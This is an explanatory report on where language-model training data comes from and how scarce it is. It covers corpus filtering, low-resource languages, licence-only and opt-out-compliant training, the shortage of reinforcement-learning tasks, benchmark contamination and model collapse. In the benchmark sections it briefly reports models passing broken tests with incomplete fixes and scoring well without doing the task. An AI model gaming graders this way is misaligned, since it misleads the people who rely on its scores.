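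More recent research studies training when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. Under ordinary training, a large model that rereads a small corpus begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. To counter this, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, set the penalty on large parameter values to about 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited computing power, the combination would need about a fifth as much data as their baseline. In 2026, the research company Q Labs reported a tenfold data saving with related methods in its *NanoGPT Slowrun*, an open contest to reach the lowest loss using only 100 million tokens of FineWeb.

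Diffusion language models may benefit even more from repeated data. They learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, so each pass over the same text is a new exercise. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) found that these models kept benefiting for about 100 passes.

These experiments used far less text than a commercial training run, and the savings may shrink at larger scales. If the savings persist, computing power can partly replace text, which would help a rich laboratory more than a university group with the same small corpus.

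### Better text for the same model

Researchers also compare corpora using a fixed number of training tokens, to separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The DataComp-LM contest has a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. Its organisers first compared existing corpora using a model with 7 billion parameters. C4 scored 34.2 on the main set of benchmarks and RefinedWeb scored 36.9.

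Their own best corpus scored 41.0. They made it with a simple classifier that kept the 10% of pages most similar to a set of good examples, taken from instruction-and-answer data and a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. When they used Wikipedia articles as the examples instead, the score was 35.7.

Hugging Face used the same method to choose FineWeb's filters, training more than 70 small models in about 80,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. It then used Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, and kept only pages that the classifier scored at least 3. This removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens, which Hugging Face published as FineWeb-Edu. With the same model and number of training tokens, switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33%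 to 37% and the score on ARC, a test of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

Such strict filtering leaves too little text for the longest training runs. A 15-trillion-token run would require more than 11 passes over FineWeb-Edu. To address this, Nvidia built *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, about 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Nvidia combined several classifiers, so a page that one of them underrated could still be included. Nemotron-CC has four times as many unique human-written tokens as DataComp-LM's best corpus, and training on it gave the same MMLU score. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens from a high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC, the score was 5.6 points higher than with DataComp-LM's corpus.

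The newest open corpora also draw on material that earlier ones left out. Hugging Face's FinePDFs, released in September 2025, contains about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files, which most web corpora skip because their text is hard to extract. Ai2's Dolma 3, released that November, selects 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.3 trillion and repeats the best documents several times. Ai2 reported that its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained on this mix, was competitive with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, which had trained on 18 trillion undisclosed tokens. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the models differ in more than their data.

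Part of the gain in all these comparisons comes from matching the data to the test. A filter that favours educational pages will help a model answer school and university questions. It may also discard fiction, conversation or dialect that would help with other tasks, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure that loss.

### Languages with less text

Most of these methods were developed on English, where a developer can discard nine pages out of ten and still have more than a trillion tokens. Few other languages have enough text to discard that much. Models for languages with less text also gain more from additional text. Under both fits of the scaling law, doubling a corpus of 5 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.13, while doubling Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens lowers it by only 0.02 to 0.03.

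Openly licensed text is scarce even in German, one of the better-supplied languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and colleagues, 2025) gathered 154 billion tokens of it from 41 sources, with a large share from old newspapers and books. That is about 1% of FineWeb's size. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with about 8 billion parameters. According to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, training on it four times would be about as useful as training on 575 billion unique tokens. But a model trained mainly on historical newspapers will know less about the present, no matter how many times the data is repeated.

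Danish has far less open text. Danish Dynaword, also openly licensed, holds only a few billion tokens, though it is more than four times as large as comparable earlier releases. Enevoldsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynaword* that most open datasets are released once and then become outdated. Anyone can add to theirs, and automatic tests check the format, quality and documentation of each addition before it is accepted. Both companies and researchers have contributed.

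For many African languages, much of the text in web corpora is unusable. In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer and colleagues, 2022), speakers checked samples from 205 single-language collections within five large public datasets and found that at least 15 contained no usable text. Common causes include badly translated pages, menu text, and language classifiers that confuse related languages.

Oladipo, Adeyemi and colleagues (2023) tested how much cleaning training data helps in *Better Quality Pre-training Data and T5 Models for African Languages*. They audited the African-language parts of mC4, the multilingual version of C4, and fetched better pages where they could to build WURA, a corpus covering 16 African languages. A model trained on WURA was more than twice as effective as Google's multilingual T5 at answering questions across languages. The two models differ in other ways, including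 how many languages they cover, so cleaner text explains only part of the gap.

Filtering cannot make up for a lack of written text. In FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 languages, the collections for many smaller languages consist largely of Bible translations and Wikipedia pages. New material for these languages has to come from speakers. The African Next Voices project, for example, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Models can also apply some of what they learn from English or a related language, which partly compensates for the shortage but helps little with local names, events and idioms.

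### Did public text run out?

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that language models would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. The forecast date became later partly because researchers had learned that filtered web pages could be as useful as books and other edited text, and that models could be trained on the same text several times.

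The period covered by the revised forecast has begun, and pretraining is still improving. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code that was kept out of training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

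The earlier slow period is consistent with a shortage of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. But OpenAI was also putting much of its effort into post-training in those years, so the slowdown may have been a choice. The recovery shows that any shortage was not a fixed limit, though outsiders cannot tell whether the recovery came from new human text, synthetic text, more computing power or better methods.

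The test material makes the figures harder to interpret. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from choosing how much code to put in the training mix, and a larger share of code would improve predictions of OpenAI's code but not necessarily of prose. Mowshowitz adds that the sample is small and that the company changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, which may have distorted the curve.

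Demand for text may also have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so a run of 10²⁶ would use about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, which gives a smaller model that is cheaper to run, it would use about 41 trillion, still well below 300 trillion. A developer can still run short of good text long before it has used all the text there is, and many websites now refuse to let AI companies use theirs.

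The forecast may still turn out to be right about the stock of text. It was not a prediction that progress would end once developers had used all of it, though people often read it that way.

### How much recent progress comes from data?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it to run experiments, produce synthetic data and do post-training.

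Researchers usually measure "algorithmic progress" as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Better data and better training methods both reduce that amount, so improvements in data count as algorithmic progress unless someone separates the two. Anthropic has not done so; 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, notes that the company gave no detailed figures for what each technique contributed.

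Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better data from the effect of better recipes for building and training models, using public methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public corpus. They then trained models with combinations of recipes and corpora from different years and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Better corpora reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

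This comparison is the most direct evidence that open data improves models, because every corpus in it was public. A small laboratory still using a 2019 corpus could switch to a 2025 one and reach the same scores with about a twelfth of the compute.

The split may differ for the largest models. Patel and Han's biggest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help small models little and large ones much more, so small experiments can undervalue them. The benchmarks may also favour data, because makers of recent corpora used scores on similar tests to choose their filters. Both problems would make data look more important than it is, but its lead of 12.0 to 3.7 is wide enough that it could still be ahead after a sizeable correction.

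Some of the progress that Kaplan describes came after pretraining. A Chinese report on his figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the pretraining loss of successive Claude models next to their scores on Anthropic's combined capabilities index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Post-training must account for most of that rise, which a better web corpus could not have produced. But by November 2026, the loss had fallen to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Pretraining had clearly improved by then, and better data is one likely reason.

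## What does a model lose if it is trained only on permitted data?

The open corpora that improved models so much between 2019 and 2025 consist mostly of web pages whose authors never agreed to AI training. A developer who wants to use only permitted text can follow one of two rules. A licence rule allows only text that is openly licensed or in the public domain, which excludes almost all of the web. An opt-out rule excludes only sites whose robots.txt files disallow AI crawlers, which so far removes less than a tenth of the text.

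A model loses more when it is trained only on openly licensed text than when it is trained without data whose owners have opted out. Models trained on openly licensed text do well on academic questions and code but worse on everyday common sense, and there is too little of this text for the longest training runs. Small models trained without opted-out data have scored almost as well on general tests as those trained with it, though they lose some medical knowledge.

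### Finding text with a genuine open licence

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) applied the licence rule strictly in *The Common Pile v0.1*, rejecting any licence that forbids commercial use or changes to the text. Their dataset, the Common Pile, holds 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, government documents, old books and wikis.

Many licence labels are wrong. People repost copyrighted work under licences they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". People can also mislabel a dataset when they adapt it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents a language model for Tamil, gives the example of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The label on a Tamil translation permits commercial use, but the licence on the English original forbids it.

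The Common Pile team therefore used only sources where they were confident the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts. They picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand instead and transcribed 1.1 million openly licensed videos. They also avoided text written by language models trained on unlicensed material, because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on it.

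Ordinary web pages took the most checking and yielded little. A program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. The team then inspected the 1,000 largest sites and kept only those that license all their content. After cleaning, 58 gigabytes remained, or about 15 billion tokens, which is a thousandth of the size of FineWeb.

Code and patents make up three quarters of the raw collection, and much of it is poor training material. Cleaning reduced the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, or roughly 460 billion tokens. The team trained a small model on each of the larger sources to see which helped most. They then used only a quarter of the patents but repeated the main collection of research papers six times, so it makes up 27% of the final mix. They call this mix the Comma dataset.

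### Why common sense suffers

Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Comma dataset averaged 40.8 across seven tests. That was better than the model trained on The Pile (39.6), which contains unlicensed text, but worse than the one trained on FineWeb (43.7).

Most of the gap to FineWeb comes from two tests of common sense. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and Comma scored 39.9 to FineWeb's 48.2. PIQA tests knowledge of how to do practical things with physical objects, and Comma scored 65.8 to FineWeb's 73.4. The two scored about the same on the academic tests, with 38.0 each on ARC and 29.5 to 29.1 on MMLU. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials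 and writing about hobbies and sport, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. A typical example of the missing text is a home cook's comment on a crème brûlée recipe.

Two other openly licensed collections did worse. KL3M scored 36.2. It excludes even text whose licence requires adaptations to carry the same licence, as Wikipedia's does, so it consists almost entirely of government documents. Common Corpus scored 37.6. It is about as large as the Common Pile but covers more languages, so it has much less of the English text that raises scores on these tests. It also includes material from OpenAlex and lacks full licence information for some documents.

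*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap in a longer experiment, which trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each corpus. The average score across 11 tests was 57% for FineWeb-Edu, 50% for Comma and 47% for the English part of Common Corpus. Comma no longer kept up on ARC, where it scored 36% on the harder questions, compared with 48% for FineWeb-Edu. Academic text is less of an advantage against a web corpus that has been filtered for educational pages.

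A looser licence rule nearly closed the gap. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combines openly licensed text with government websites, pages that contain the name of an open licence, YouTube Commons and a large amount of synthetic maths, code and instructions. A model trained on it scored 56% in the comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on MixtureVitae. It caught up almost entirely because of its results on MMLU and one other test that seems to reward practice with instructions. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 64% to 59%. Nguyen and colleagues required the models that generated the synthetic text to have permissive licences, but those models may have been trained on text that was not permitted, so MixtureVitae would fail the Common Pile's rule.

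### Comma against larger training runs

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two models with 7 billion parameters, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The table compares them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. HumanEval is a programming test, and the average covers 11 tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | MMLU | ARC (harder questions) | HumanEval | HellaSwag | PIQA |
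|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 36.5 | 62.6 | 70.8 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 44.5 | 19.9 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 26.1 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 43.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 94.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

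Comma has a higher average score than Meta's LLaMA models at both training lengths, but only because it does better on code. On the nine tests without programming, LLaMA leads Comma by 59.9 to 58.9, and Llama 2 leads by 62.1 to 60.6. The comparison also makes Comma's data look better than it is, because Meta released both models in 2023 and Comma's developers could draw on two more years of research into filtering and training. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained entirely on openly licensed text performed about as well as the leading open-weight models of two years earlier.

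The longer Comma run used the 1-trillion-token mix twice, so the model was trained on some sources up to 16 times. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 16 passes over a text are about as useful as one pass over 10.6 times as much new text. Kandpal and colleagues expect a mix designed for 2 trillion tokens would do better.

The comparison also includes Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to show what a much longer run achieves. Qwen3 trained on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run and scores 27 points higher on MMLU and 50 points higher on HumanEval. The two models differ in much besides the amount of data, so these gaps cannot show how much Comma would improve with more openly licensed text. But on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, Qwen3 is less than a point ahead of LLaMA despite 36 times as much training, and Comma gained only 1.8 points when its training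 doubled. Comma's weakness in common sense therefore seems to come from a shortage of the right kind of text, which repeating the same sources will not fix.

A developer who follows the licence rule strictly also cannot yet match the size of the largest training runs on human-written text alone. A 36-trillion-token run would need 78 passes over the 460-billion-token Comma dataset, and by the same formula, no number of passes could make the dataset worth more than about 7.5 trillion new tokens. The supply is growing, though, as about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

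### The data compliance gap

The opt-out rule leaves far more text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured its cost as the data compliance gap:

gap = score with all crawled text − score with opted-out sites removed

The two models must differ only in their training data. Common Crawl's archive still contains pages from sites that have since begun blocking crawlers. Fan and colleagues therefore checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the sites in FineWeb-Edu and dropped the sites that blocked any of the main AI crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens.

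They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Averaged over ten general tests, the compliant model scored 42.8 and the model trained on the full corpus scored 42.5. That small lead is probably noise. It depends on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, where the compliant model scored 57.5 and the full-corpus model scored 52.2. Without Winogrande, the full-corpus model leads 41.4 to 41.1.

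Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if news publishers opted out in large numbers. They removed 1,158 news sites from the compliant corpus, another 4% of the tokens, and a model trained on the rest scored 42.6. It did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. Other sites presumably cover the same events, and some republish the articles.

The compliant model did perform worse on more specialised questions. It was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements that people wrote to deceive language models.

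The clearest loss was in medicine. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a compliant model, already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, on 100 billion more, with or without some of the excluded sites. Adding back medical sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research knowledge, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on questions about health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news or maths sites changed these scores by about a point at most. One likely reason is that the medical sites among the 50 largest excluded sites hold about 10 billion tokens, while the news sites hold about 1 billion.

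A developer can legitimately recover some of this text, because a site may block crawlers while its pages carry an open licence. BioMed Central, one of the excluded medical sites, is an open-access publisher, and many of its articles are also in PubMed Central, a public archive that the Common Pile uses. The opt-out filter also removes Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but its users' posts are openly licensed, and the Common Pile team took them from a published copy. These posts make up 13% of Comma's training mix.

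Restricting training to permitted data can also reduce accuracy when a developer fine-tunes a finished model for a narrow task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 1.2 points when a model was trained on only the 1,431 permissively licensed articles in a set of 2,657. The permitted set was little more than half the size of the full set, so the drop may come from having fewer articles rather than from which ones were missing.

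### Apertus, a large model that honours opt-outs

A Swiss group that included several of the same researchers applied the opt-out rule to much larger models. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The group trained both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

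The team ranked websites by how much text they supply, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and downloaded their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team removed its pages from every year back to 2013. They kept sites whose robots.txt files they could not retrieve. The filter removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

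The table gives scores before post-training. OLMo 2 comes from Ai2, and the factual average includes tests in many languages, which suit Apertus.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
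| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus is about as good as Llama 3.1 8B. The larger one matches Llama 3.1 70B in language understanding but is much weaker in factual knowledge, scoring almost 11 points lower on MMLU. It is also behind OLMo 2 32B, which is less than half its size.

Opt-outs are unlikely to be the main reason the larger Apertus model fell well behind, because the smaller one also used filtered data and did not. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, too low. They had no time to test other values at that scale. They also removed toxic pages and used a training method that discourages word-for-word memorisation, either of which may have contributed. Missing pages may still explain part of the shortfall, since a bigger model can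 absorb more rare facts and so can lose more when pages are removed. Separating these causes would require a second 70-billion-parameter model, trained in the same way on unfiltered data.

### Would a frontier model lose more?

The models that Fan and colleagues trained were too small to reveal some losses. On one of the ten general tests, which has five options per question, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The researchers also had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write 1,000 four-option questions about *New York Times* articles. The full-corpus model scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8%. A model that has learned almost nothing from a newspaper cannot lose much when the newspaper is removed from its training data, but a larger model might lose more.

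The evidence on longer training is mixed. The medical sites made little difference after training on 100 billion tokens in total, but a clear difference after 1.7 trillion. On a broader set of factual questions, however, the gaps shrank with longer training.

The experiments also held the number of training tokens fixed. FineWeb-Edu has far more than 100 billion tokens, so the compliant model was trained on other pages in place of the missing ones. A frontier developer that wants all the good text it can find would have less to train on. But the effect should be small. Under either fit of the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, training Chinchilla on 8% less data would raise its loss by 0.1 to 0.2%. That estimate assumes the missing pages are average, so it does not account for losing pages on a subject that few other sites explain well.

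Republished copies make the measured gap harder to interpret. The filter works by site, so an article stays in the corpus if a blog has copied it. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that share an identical run of 50 words or tokens with a *New York Times* page. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the compliant one. The near-zero gap therefore measures how much performance a model loses when its developer obeys robots.txt, which may be much less than it would lose without the articles altogether. If publishers got the copies taken down too, the gap could widen. While the copies remain, they defeat much of the purpose of opting out.

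The disadvantage of openly licensed text may also change with scale. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the differences between most corpora widened as models grew, which would put Comma further behind. But MixtureVitae rose from eighth of nine corpora at 130 million parameters to fourth at 1.7 billion, so a ranking from small models is weak evidence of how corpora would rank for models hundreds of times larger.

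More sites have been opting out, so a filter from January 2025 probably removes less than compliance would require today. Universities usually cannot buy permission from the publishers they most need, as large companies can, so the developers of fully open models are likely to lose the most by complying.

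## Does open text still matter when models learn from tasks and synthetic data?

The largest developers now use most of their computing power for post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate that post-training rose from 5% to 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Their total computing power grew greatly over the same period, so they may still be doing more pretraining than before.

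Open text still matters because post-training only works on a model that has already learned a lot from text, and because developers make much of their post-training data from open text and code. But open text is no longer enough, since post-training also needs tasks, and few good ones are open.

### Why tasks are scarcer than documents

Since 2025, post-training has centred on reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

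Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that developers of open models lack the raw material for this. Hall's organisation, Open Athena, trains a fully open family of models called Marin. Pretraining uses documents, which people had spent decades writing, digitising and archiving for other reasons. Reinforcement learning uses tasks, and each task has four parts:

- **A world** in which the model acts, and which returns to the same starting state for every attempt.
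- **An intent**, meaning what somebody wants done.
- **Tools** for acting in the world.
- **A grader** that judges how well the result fulfils the intent.

A model can learn how people write about crème brûlée from a comment on an online recipe. But it cannot practise making the dessert, because web text doesn't provide a kitchen, ingredients or anyone to taste the result.

Hall's main exception is software. Programmers keep every past version of their code, write down the bugs they want fixed, and write automated tests that check the fixes. This is probably one reason AI agents became good at programming first. Even in software, some of the information was never recorded, so Hall compares building tasks to manufacturing rather than to cleaning up web pages.

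### How 93,139 code changes became 500 tasks

The best-known attempt to turn open-source software into tasks is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a programming test. It uses pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, collected from 12 popular Python projects.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 93,139 |
| Accepted, linked to a reported issue, and included changes to the tests | 11,407 |
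| Ran successfully, with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it | 2,294 |
| Kept after OpenAI reviewed a sample of 1,699 | 500 |

The first filter removed changes with no clear intent or grader. The second required a working copy of each project as it was at the time, with the right versions of the other software it used. Jimenez and colleagues set these up by hand for each release. About 2.5% of the original pull requests became tasks.

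They also built a training set of about 19,000 examples from 37 other projects. It is much larger partly because they did not require changes to the tests. A model can learn from these examples by imitating the programmers' fixes, but many lack the grader that reinforcement learning needs.

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks. According to Hall, they flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which most leading developers then used to report progress.

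Many of those 500 were also broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole set. The audit did not cover the other 362. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mention, so a programmer who fixes the fault with a function of another name fails.

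### When a test becomes training data

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the test was contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the questions or answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the tasks: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each reproduced the original fix or details of the instructions for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the program.

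In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. The top score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score only about 70%, so the top model must have passed roughly a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

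OpenAI blames the source of the tasks. Programmers write issues and pull requests to work with one another, often over a long discussion, and they write tests to check one particular change. They don't intend this material to define a self-contained problem with a fair marking scheme.

The leak also shows how open tests differ from open text. Text is non-rival, but a public test loses value once a developer has trained on it, because nobody can then use it to judge that developer's models fairly. Some authors therefore publish only part of their work. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) releases three tasks under an open licence and withholds 18, which researchers can request and companies can license. Each released copy contains a unique string of characters, so that developers can find the copy in a training corpus and remove it.

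Contamination matters much less for tasks meant for training, since models are supposed to learn from them, but bad graders are just as much of a problem. A test that rejects correct work trains a model to guess at unstated requirements, and one that accepts incomplete work rewards shortcuts.

### What is already open

Plenty of post-training data is open text, so Hall's title would be too strong if it meant that none is open. Ai2's Tülu 3 collection (2024) has about 939,000 sample instructions and answers. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has more than 40,000 human judgements of which of two answers is better, under a licence that requires only attribution. Reward models (programs that score answers) trained on it beat the previous best by about ten points on two tests. For reasoning, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) released 1.2 million worked answers to questions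 in maths, code and science.

Open data for agents is newer. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) published 100,000 recordings of a model carrying out tasks on a computer. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to imitate the recordings, and its average score on seven tests of agents rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. The same model averaged 40.9% when trained on Nvidia's open Nemotron-Terminal data, which has 264,000 examples. But on medical tasks, it scored 62.6% with Nvidia's data and 47.8% with the OpenThoughts-Agent data.

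These recordings are also a kind of text. Fewer projects publish complete tasks that a model can attempt itself. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, opened a public hub for such tasks in 2025. *SETA* (2026) released more than 4,500 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, each with a working environment and a grader. Reinforcement learning on these tasks brought the small model Qwen3-8B to 12% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of similar tasks. Raoof and colleagues measured the same model at 2.2% without such training.

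Outside software, builders often have to create the training environment themselves. *CUA-Gym* (2026) notes that real websites require logins, limit the number of visits and change constantly, so it uses imitation applications that can be reset to a chosen state. An imitation mail program can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. *WebAnything* (2026) also packages local versions of websites with fixed starting data. Open web pages are useful here as examples to copy, even though agents cannot train on the live sites.

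### How good are the open tasks?

Developers' experience with open tasks supports a narrower version of Hall's argument, that open tasks exist but good ones are scarce. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams, using 147 environments with 2.2 million tasks in total. Their company, General Reasoning, had built most of the environments itself, but it also used at least ten open collections and had trouble with nearly all of them. Some had incomplete instructions or no reference solution, and in others the model could score well without doing the task. Making them usable "took significant work". The company plans to release the repaired versions, which would save others from repeating it.

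The model trained on only 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks, so the total is also a poor measure of how much training they provided. A smaller set of varied, well-checked tasks would probably be a more useful public resource than millions of doubtful ones.

Marin's Snowball model shows how well a fully open model can perform. Its developers pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens and published the data and code for every stage. Feuer, who worked on Snowball, estimates in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) that it matches OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model and trails the best open-weight models of similar size by 9 to 15 months. Feuer notes that other new laboratories get around the shortage of open data by buying closed datasets from brokers. Snowball's developers also had to build much of their own training software, so the data shortage explains only part of the lag.

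Free-riding is a bigger problem for tasks than for web text, because somebody has to pay to build and test each task. Idahl argues in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* that open projects should put at least 80% of their computing power into data. A model often becomes outdated within months, but the next model can use the same data. This argument is strongest for data that other projects can share, since each would otherwise have to produce its own.

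Even a large supply of good tasks would not remove the need for text. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, its average score on three agent benchmarks rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they first trained it on recorded attempts at tasks, reinforcement learning raised its score from 15.1% to 21.7%. A model that almost always fails has few successes to learn from, so it needs earlier training, beginning with pretraining on text, before reinforcement learning can help much.

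### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can also write training data. A developer may have a model rephrase a web page, invent an exercise from a textbook passage, or answer a question so that another model can imitate the answer. This synthetic data can be cleaner and more varied than the original text, as in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC.

If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, quality falls. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a similar dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors and eventually produced nonsense. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the decline was much smaller.

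A bell curve shows how this happens. Suppose someone measures *n* people's heights, fits a curve to them, draws *n* new heights from the curve and repeats the process with those. A sample usually contains too few very tall and very short people. If the fit uses the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance, a measure of spread, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* each round. With 100 heights, only 37% of the original variance remains on average after 100 rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that the variance eventually reaches zero, so that everyone has the same height. Similarly, in text, rare words, facts and styles disappear first.

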